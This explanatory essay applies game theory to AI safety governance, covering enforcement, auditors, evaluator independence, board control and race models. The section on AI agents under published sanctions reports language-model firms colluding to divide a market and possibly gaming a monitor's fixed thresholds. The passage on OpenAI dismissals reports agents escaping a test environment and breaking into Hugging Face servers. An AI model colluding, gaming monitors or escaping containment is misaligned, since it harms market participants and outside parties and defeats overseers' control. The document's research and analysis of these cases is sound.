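Standard theory predicts that none of these changes would matter in a game with a fixed end, because promises are not binding and nobody should pay to punish someone when the whole group shares the benefit. Yet most players kept their promises. They could see only the group's total investment, so they could not identify a cheat, but scolding an unknown "scumbucket" was often enough to make the cheat comply again. Players also paid 5 to 20 cents to fine others 10 to 80 cents. They did this more often when the fee was low and the fine was large relative to the fee.

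Punishment without talk achieved little, because the cost of the fines wiped out the gains. Some fined players also took revenge by fining low investors, whom they suspected of fining them, so some of the fines fell on the most cooperative people in the group. A single conversation beforehand raised the result to 69 per cent, even after deducting the cost of the fines. The groups that wrote their own agreements broke them only 4 per cent of the time. This last result is weaker because only six groups took part, and the four that reached an agreement may have been more cooperative to begin with.

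The experiments give some reason to think that AI firms would respond better to penalties if they had first agreed on what counts as a proper test. But the players learned the group's exact investment after every round, whereas a developer cannot see how thoroughly its rival has tested a model. Players also broke more promises when the temptation was greater. When they could talk before each round, those with 10 tokens broke 5 per cent of their promises and those with 25 broke 13 per cent. The profit from releasing a major model first is far larger than anything at stake in a laboratory.

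The players were also the only people harmed by overuse, so an agreement that suited them was a good one. But most of the people who would be harmed by an untested model are outside the companies that release it, so developers who met to set a testing standard might agree on one they could all pass easily.

### A fine for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay whenever a parent came late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (then a little under $3) per child when a parent came ten or more minutes late. They abolished the fine twelve weeks later. The other four centres never had a fine.

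| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled in the centres that introduced a fine for it, and it did not fall when the fine ended. A low chance of detection cannot explain this, because teachers always knew who was late.

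Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. The original contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, and they may have feared that a centre would eventually refuse to keep their child. Once the centres set a fine, parents had reason to believe that this was the worst the centres would do. They still believed this after the fine ended, so they had no reason to become punctual again. *A Fine is a Price* takes its title from the related idea that the fine turned the teachers' extra care into a commodity, as *Is a Fine Still a Price?* describes it. Parents who had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher now felt that they were paying for a service.

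If the second explanation is right, the deterrent effect of a fine can't simply be added to that of conscience. Suppose guilt lowers each developer's payoff by 1.5 when it skips a test, so that "both test" is an equilibrium. A regulator then introduces a fine with an expected value of 0.5. If executives come to see the fine as the price of skipping and their guilt falls to 0.3, the total deterrent drops from 1.5 to 0.8. Skipping is dominant again, and abolishing the fine would leave a deterrent of only 0.3.

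The fine in Haifa was small. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large one would probably have stopped parents from coming late, and they do not claim that fines generally backfire. Their study covered only ten centres in one part of one city, so it shows that a small fine can fail badly, but not how often this happens.

Companies may have less guilt for a fine to remove than parents do. A large developer's lawyers probably treat many rules as costs already, although the engineers who decide how carefully to test may think more like the parents. The explanation about information applies more directly to AI firms. Firms can learn from a law with a low maximum fine the worst that can happen to them, and a firm that had feared losing the right to sell its model may be reassured. A regulator that can also suspend a model after repeated breaches avoids giving that reassurance.

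### AI agents under published sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, used a simulated market to test Pierucci and colleagues' proposal for governing AI agents. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. This is a Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. Lin and colleagues (2024) had found that language models in such a market often divide it between them, with each firm specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival, so that both face less competition. The models in that study did this without communicating or being told to collude.

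Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of rules. In the first, the agents tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output for signs of collusion and applied a published series of sanctions. The sanctions began with a warning, rose to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profits, and could end in suspension from the market. Firms that corrected their behaviour could earn relief. Before each round, every agent received a notice of its own status and its rival's.

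The condition for deterrence is a version of Becker's,

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to sanctions, S is the expected loss from those sanctions, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. It assumes nothing about whether the agents accept the rule.

Each set of rules had 90 runs, spread across three models and their three possible pairs. A score from 0 to 4 measured how strongly each market showed signs of collusion.

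| | No rule | Written ban | Published sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference to collusion. One model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with the ban than without it, while another, Grok-4 Fast, colluded less. In Ostrom's grammar, the ban was a norm because it had no "or else", meaning a penalty for breaking it. Sanctions reduced collusion for every model and every pair.

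However, announcing the sanctions did not make agents obey from the start. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. If legal play had been plainly best for every agent, there would have been little to punish. The agents seem to have learned from being punished. That is an acceptable way to stop price-fixing in a simulation, but a poor way to prevent a disaster when even one is too many.

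It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the sanctions. The regular notices included instructions to diversify production and the number of good rounds still needed for relief, whereas the written ban never changed. A fourth group that received the notices without fines would have helped to separate the two effects. The program also monitored the same signs of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to score collusion, so agents could improve their score by avoiding those signs even if they found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

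The failure of the written ban is the most useful result for companies that develop AI, because it suggests that a prohibition alone may do little when breaking it is profitable. The success of the sanctions is harder to apply to AI companies. The program had complete data on every firm's output and took fines directly from profits, and the agents could not appeal, lobby or move abroad. A regulator of AI developers would have none of these advantages.

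The experiment is better evidence about AI agents that trade on a company's behalf, since a marketplace could record their offers and deduct penalties automatically. But it used two-firm markets and small models from 2025, and more capable agents may more quickly find which kinds of collusion the monitor misses.

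## Who controls the enforcers

Unlike a monitoring program, an inspector can take a bribe. A fine for skipping a safety test won't deter anyone if the inspector who discovers the breach agrees not to report it. A guardian is anyone whose job is to enforce rules on others, such as an inspector, auditor, company board or court.

### Guards for the guards

Hurwicz took the title of his Nobel lecture from the Roman poet Juvenal, who suggested that a husband gains nothing by having his wife guarded, because he cannot trust the guards either. If every guardian needs another guardian, the chain of guardians never ends. Plato was more optimistic, and in the *Republic* he has Glaucon call it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz observed that many societies enforce their rules fairly well, and he described several ways the chain can end.

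Some guardians value the rules for their own sake. Hurwicz calls them intervenors and gives certain judges as an example. Intervenors also need the power, money or standing to discourage misconduct by the guardians below them. A society that relies on intervenors has to find them, and corrupt candidates have an incentive to pose as intervenors.

Voters can be the final check on enforcers. Suppose inspectors and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. The threat of being voted out gives the supervisors a reason to discipline the inspectors. This works only if voters learn about the corruption and care about it more than about other issues on the ballot. For example, voters might never hear that a regulator had been lenient with an AI developer unless something went wrong.

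Guardians can also watch one another. In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Three guards are enough if being watched keeps each one honest, but they could also agree to share the treasure. Myerson adds that watching a watcher is hard work, because to judge whether guard 3 is doing the job, guard 1 has to know what guard 2 has been doing. He concludes that the members of such a circle have to hear evidence and judge one another together.

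Ambition can lead officials to fight corruption even when principle does not. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials set up a sting operation that led to arrests. They had not been elected, but the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Ambition helps only where exposing corruption is good for a career. An official who hopes to work for a developer one day may choose not to investigate closely.

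### The price of an honest inspector

Gary Becker and George Stigler worked out in 1974 how much an official must stand to lose. Suppose abusing the office brings a gain of G, and the official loses rewards worth S if someone discovers the abuse, which happens with probability q. Honesty is at least as good for the official if qS ≥ G, or

S ≥ G / q.

Suppose an inspector catches one of the two developers skipping a test. The developer would be better off paying any bribe smaller than the fine, so the bribe can be almost as large as the fine. The table shows the stake that keeps the inspector honest.

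| Fine, and largest bribe | Stake if the chance of discovery is 0.5 | Stake if it is 0.25 | Stake if it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

Raising the fine from 6 to 10 made testing the dominant strategy for both developers, but it also makes inspectors more expensive to keep honest. This is another drawback of catching few offenders and fining them heavily, since a fine of 250 would require a stake of 500 even if half of all bribes were discovered.

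Bribery weakens a fine but doesn't necessarily make it useless. If the inspector and the developer agree on a bribe of half the fine, a developer with a 0.25 chance of being caught expects to lose 1.25 under a fine of 10 and 0.75 under a fine of 6. The fine of 10 still deters a developer that expects its rival to test, because skipping tests then gains it only 1, but the fine of 6 no longer deters any developer.

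Punishing the developer as well makes bribes smaller. If the developer must pay the full fine whenever someone discovers the bribe, a bribe with a 0.5 chance of discovery gives the developer only a 0.5 chance of escaping the fine. The developer would then offer at most 3 to avoid a fine of 6, or 5 to avoid a fine of 10, and the stakes in the first column would fall to 6 and 10.

The stake usually comes from pay. If inspectors earn 1 a year more than they could elsewhere, they must expect to keep the job for about 12 years to have a stake of 12. An inspector close to retirement has little to lose unless dismissal also means losing a pension. Becker and Stigler considered letting enforcers keep the fines they collect, so that no bribe could earn them more than an honest report. But an inspector paid this way would also profit from accusing innocent developers.

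### Judges who gain from a conviction

Becker and Stigler proposed recovering the cost of high pay by having each new official post a bond, which would be returned on retirement if no evidence of abuse had emerged. Myerson points out that this creates a new moral hazard for rulers, because a ruler who can sell an office gains by convicting its holder and selling it again. Honest officials then have less reason to stay honest, because they may lose their bond anyway.

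In Myerson's model, a ruler can see crises in a province but not how well its governor behaves. Crises happen more often under a corrupt governor, so the ruler must reduce the governor's expected future rewards after each one. But a governor who expects too little will rebel.

Suppose rebellion is worth 10 to the governor, and each crisis must cost the governor 5 to make corruption unprofitable. If the ruler owes the governor future rewards worth 18 when a crisis occurs, the debt should fall to 13. But another crisis would then reduce it to 8, and the governor would rebel because rebellion is worth more. The ruler therefore holds a trial. The governor has a 13/15 chance (about 87 per cent) of returning to office and being owed 15, and otherwise gets nothing, which is worth 13 on average.

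The ruler would prefer to dismiss the governor every time and sell the office. Only the other high officials can prevent this, because the ruler depends on them and they would stop trusting a ruler who cheated a colleague. They have to see the trial to know whether it was fair. Myerson suggests this is one reason rulers throughout history have kept courts and councils.

### Regulatory capture

A regulator can favour an industry without taking bribes. Economists call this regulatory capture. Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain the regulation they want, because the benefits are concentrated and the costs are spread thinly. Suppose a lax rule gains each of ten firms $400,000 and costs each of a million users $5. The users lose $5 million in total and the firms gain only $4 million, but each firm has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist, while $5 is too little to motivate a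 user to write to a legislator.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. This fits his theory, although heavier trucks may also have been more useful in farming states.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added private information in 1991. In their model, a legislature relies on an agency to find out a firm's costs, and the firm may persuade the agency to hide what it finds. Under the regulator's menu of safety tests, a low-cost developer makes a profit of 2. It would lose that profit if an official proved that its costs were low, so it would pay a bribe of up to 2 to keep the proof hidden. If the regulator instead paid every developer 9 for a thorough test, the low-cost developer's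 profit would be 5, and so would the largest bribe it would pay.

The legislature can respond by rewarding officials for evidence or by choosing rules that leave less profit to protect. A favour often costs the firm more than it is worth to the official, and the reward only has to exceed what it is worth to the official. For example, if a future job costs the developer 2 but is worth 1 to the official, a reward of just over 1 is enough.

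Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes enforcers more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who left for private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because being tough let them demonstrate their skill to future employers.

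Critics of capture theory point to cases in which an organised industry lost. In 1980, for example, the United States deregulated trucking over the opposition of established trucking companies and their main union. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argued that scholars often allege capture on weak evidence. A decision that pleases an industry may also be the right one, so anyone alleging capture has to show what the public interest required and that the industry caused the regulator to depart from it. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for favouritism than for proving it in a particular case.

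### Auditors who did not depend on the plants

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so the auditor had reason to fear losing the client after an unfavourable report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

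The trial covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly through reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest people.

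Becker and Stigler's condition helps explain the results. Random assignment and central payment reduced the gain from a false report, and repeat measurements raised the chance of discovery. The trial made all three changes at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also depended on a regulator that acted on the reports, since accurate figures would otherwise have given the plants no reason to clean up.

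A separate experiment by the same four researchers suggests that chance should not replace all official judgement. They estimated in 2018 that inspections of plants chosen by the Gujarat regulator reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections, because officials concentrated on the worst polluters.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers also choose who evaluates them. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access to its models. Suppose continued access is worth 10 to an evaluator, and a harsh report lowers the chance of keeping it from 90 to 50 per cent. A lenient report is worth 4 more to the evaluator than a harsh one. If outsiders would discover undue leniency only one time in ten, and discovery would destroy the evaluator's reputation, that reputation must be worth at least 40 to keep the evaluator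 honest.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic began doing so in October with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

METR had access to Anthropic's evidence but did not control what it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had affected important evidence. Because of the redactions, readers cannot check much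 of METR's reasoning, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

Before the assessment, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not fill this role. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objected to the comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. The objection about authority is hard to answer while access remains voluntary, although an evaluator that can publish can do some damage to a company's reputation.

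OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one set of terms:

- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access.
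- OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside the company.
- Transluce may disclose refused requests and any restrictions that affected its conclusions.
- The safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, receives the full report.

Transluce says this is not employee-like access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from requesting redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

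Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that evaluators need to interview employees to discover what they have missed (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

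Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but harder to justify when the finding is that a safety team was too small.

Applying the Gujarat design would mean charging all developers a levy, having a public body assign evaluators, and paying a second team to repeat some of the work. Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult, because few organisations can assess a frontier model and some may have conflicts of interest. Repeating the work would also be difficult, because two competent engineers should agree about a chimney's particulate emissions but may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Central funding and a legal right of access would be easier to copy, and they would remove much of the evaluator's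 reason to please the developer.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

A company's board is supposed to control its executives from inside. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Investors had no vote on the board, and even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, could not overrule it.

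The board had the right to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who followed. About 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Many also had shares to sell in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. If they left, the board would control a company with hardly any staff, and their work would continue at Microsoft, where the board had no authority. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

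The directors could have foreseen some of this by working backwards from how employees and investors could respond. They also gave the staff very few details, so in Myerson's terms they held a trial that the people whose trust they needed could not witness. The board itself had lacked information before the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

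WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board, attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, although people often describe it as a dispute about safety. The firm also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The case is therefore evidence about the limits of a board's formal power, whether or not the decision was right.

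OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported that former employees and outside experts had urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring. OpenAI reached an arrangement with the two states in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model.

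Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The critics argue that the nine have to choose between the Foundation's mission and investors' returns. Adding independent directors would reduce that conflict, but the directors of 2023 were largely independent of investors and still could not enforce their decision. A safety committee that wanted to halt a release would need enough staff willing to carry out the order, and probably a regulator or court to back it.

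### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are often the first to know about a danger, so outside guardians depend on them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. In September, a letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that the company might have limited an independent audit of the incident.

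On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

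The three replied in an open letter. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking information to the press and wrote that they had stayed within the mandates of their jobs. They gave a separate account of each case:

- Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. He also said publicly that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.
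- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

OpenAI disputed their version, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. OpenAI did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

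The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and well-meaning employees can still break rules about information. But OpenAI was the subject of METR's investigation and also judged how its own employee had dealt with METR. Because OpenAI had an interest in the result and nobody else can see the evidence, its judgement is hard to believe even if it was fair.

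The effect on other employees depends on what they believe about the dismissals. Suppose an employee's job is worth 20 more than the next best one, and the employee thinks that speaking frankly to an auditor carries a 5 per cent risk of dismissal. The expected loss is 1, which may be enough to keep the employee quiet about a minor doubt. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would lower the risk for employees who follow them. Letting the Foundation's safety committee hear the evidence before a dismissal would also help, if staff trusted the committee to be independent of the executives.

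## Agreements without a higher authority

A regulator or a court might force a company to obey its own safety committee, but no such body can force the United States or China to keep an agreement. Rival governments can make only self-enforcing agreements, which each party keeps because doing so serves its own interest. Rival companies are in the same position where no law covers what they do.

### The threat to stop cooperating

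When the two developers meet only once, both skip the test. If they expect to meet again, each can threaten to stop testing if the other does. Suppose they release models in repeated rounds, with the original payoffs in each. Both get 3 if both test and 2 if both skip. If only one tests, the tester gets 0 and the skipper gets 4. Suppose also that each follows grim trigger, a strategy of testing until the other skips and then skipping in every later round.

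Whether this is an equilibrium depends on the discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth now. Impatience lowers d, and so does doubt that there will be a next round. A developer that would value the next round at 90 per cent of this one, but thinks it has only an 80 per cent chance of happening, has a d of 0.72.

Testing for ever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d). A developer that cheats gets 4 now and 2 in every later round. Testing is at least as good if

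3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.5. Cheating gains a developer 1 now and costs it 1 in every later round, so it pays only for a developer that cares little about later rounds.

The threat is credible because a developer whose rival has started skipping does best by skipping too. Repetition makes mutual testing possible but doesn't guarantee it. "Both always skip" remains an equilibrium at every value of d, and results called folk theorems show that patient players can sustain many other outcomes. The threat also works only if the developers don't know which round will be the last. If both knew it would be round 10, both would skip in that round. Skipping in round 9 would then have no effect on what the rival did next, so both would skip in round 9 too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

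### How delay weakens the threat

The figure of 0.5 assumes that each developer learns after every round what the other did. Suppose the rival takes k rounds to discover cheating. The cheat then gets 4 in each of those rounds and 2 afterwards, and testing is at least as good if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 4(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + 2dᵏ/(1 − d),

which simplifies to dᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds before discovery | Lowest discount factor that sustains testing |
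|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

A developer with a discount factor (d) of 0.9 therefore keeps the agreement if its rival would discover cheating within six rounds, but not if discovery would take seven. If d is below 1 mainly because any new release might end the race, faster releases also reduce the number of months that cheating can go undetected before the agreement fails. A six-month inspection lasts one round if developers release a model twice a year, but three rounds if they release one every two months.

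Inspectors may also miss a breach. If they have a chance p of discovering a skipped test in any round, mutual testing holds as long as

p ≥ (1 − d)/d.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of detecting a violation is enough to sustain an agreement, but with a discount factor of 0.6 the chance must be at least 67 per cent. Better verification can therefore make up for impatience, which is useful because governments can improve their inspections more easily than they can make each other patient.

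False alarms are also a danger, since under grim trigger a single one ends cooperation for good. A shorter punishment is safer. With a discount factor of 0.9, one round of retaliation lowers a cheat's payoff by only 0.9, less than the 1 it gained. Two rounds lower it by 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which outweighs the gain, and the developers can then go back to testing.

### When one lead settles the race

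The threat works only if the cheated developer can still retaliate. Suppose a one-round lead decides the race permanently, so the cheater gets 4 in every later round and its rival gets 0. Cheating is then worth 4/(1 − d) and testing 3/(1 − d), so cheating is better at every value of d, even if the rival discovers it afterwards.

If a lead is decisive only with probability s, and retaliation follows otherwise, the discount factor must be at least 1/(2(1 − s)). This minimum is 0.67 when s is 25 per cent and rises to 1 when s reaches 50 per cent, which no developer that discounts the future can meet. Verification can still sustain the agreement, but only if it reveals cheating early enough for others to stop it or catch up.

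### Treaties that are small or shallow

When an agreement has many parties, each can hope that the others will keep the agreement going without its help. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied how many countries would stay in a treaty that any of them is free to leave.

Suppose ten countries can each limit a harmful activity. A country that does so loses 3.5 units, but its action gives each of the ten, including itself, 1 unit. A country that acts alone has a net loss of 2.5 units, so none does, although each would gain 6.5 if all ten acted. Treaty members gain from limiting the activity together only if there are at least four of them.

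| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0, because the other three stop |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 |

The treaty settles at four members because all four are essential, while any member of a larger treaty could leave and still benefit from the others' restraint. With four members, the total gain is 26 out of a possible 65.

If restraint costs 8.5 instead, a treaty needs nine members, and nine will stay. But they produce a gain of only 13.5, and full cooperation would produce only 15. This illustrates Barrett's main finding that a self-enforcing treaty can keep many members only when they have little to gain by cooperating.

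Negotiators can also attract members by asking for less. Barrett later showed that countries may do better with modest duties that everyone accepts than with demanding ones that only a few do. In the extreme case, a treaty requires only what its members would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that this is one reason high compliance is weak evidence that a treaty works.

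A treaty can gain members without weakening its requirements if it penalizes countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted members' trade in those chemicals with non-members. Suppose that in the first example each member's boycott lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5. Joining otherwise lowers a country's payoff by 2.5, so a country does better by joining once there are more than five members. A treaty of all ten is then stable, but the first six still have to be persuaded to join.

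Few companies can train the most capable AI models, so even a small treaty might include most of them. But incomplete membership could do more damage than it does with pollution. In Barrett's setting, four countries out of ten achieve four-tenths of the restraint. With AI, one major developer outside an agreement could leave almost as much risk as before, Anton Leicht warns in the question-and-answer article *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

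### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of an AI race, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, which is the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

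Suppose one of two teams leads by Δ and both know it. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower does better by overtaking if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead reduces it to 40 per cent.

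Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It averages 67 per cent when both teams know both capabilities, because closely matched teams cut safety to stay ahead. Inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping an agreement may also reveal how far the rival has got, which could make the race more dangerous if the agreement collapses.

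The teams in this model race once and cannot make agreements. Some later work changes the payoffs. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is powerful enough to be worth racing for, it is also dangerous enough to make the race a mistake. They called this a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to cooperate if it trusted the other to do the same.

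Suppose that whenever either of the two developers skips the test, there is a 40 per cent chance of a disaster that reduces both payoffs to 0. A lone skipper then expects 2.4 instead of 4, and two skippers expect 1.2 each instead of 2. Each developer now prefers to test if its rival tests, but still prefers to skip if its rival skips, so "both skip" remains an equilibrium. Testing is the better choice if a developer thinks its rival is at least 67 per cent likely to test. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of disaster passes 25 per cent.

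*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies instead on threats of force. They expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. This would prevent a state from gaining a decisive lead if rivals noticed its attempt in time, but a false alarm could start a war.

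In November 2026, Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the two-developer game, this is false if the game is played only once with the original payoffs. It can be true if disaster is likely enough, or if the rivals are patient and detect cheating quickly, but in both cases each side must still expect the other to hold back. The argument therefore depends on detection, and in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly maintain that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

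### The campaign to pace the frontier

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began considering a joint slowdown. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adopted, although people still set the direction of research.

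Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said this would be hard to arrange because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many other uses, and a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead. An agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change who was ahead.

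A promise to pause if others pause is a conditional strategy like grim trigger, except that it starts by waiting for others to cooperate. If every developer waits for the others to pause first, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The text, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It said that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the same point in game-theoretic terms. The statement did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international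 coordination to pace automated research* notes. Fortune (2026) suggests that the wording may have been careful because US officials had recently restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

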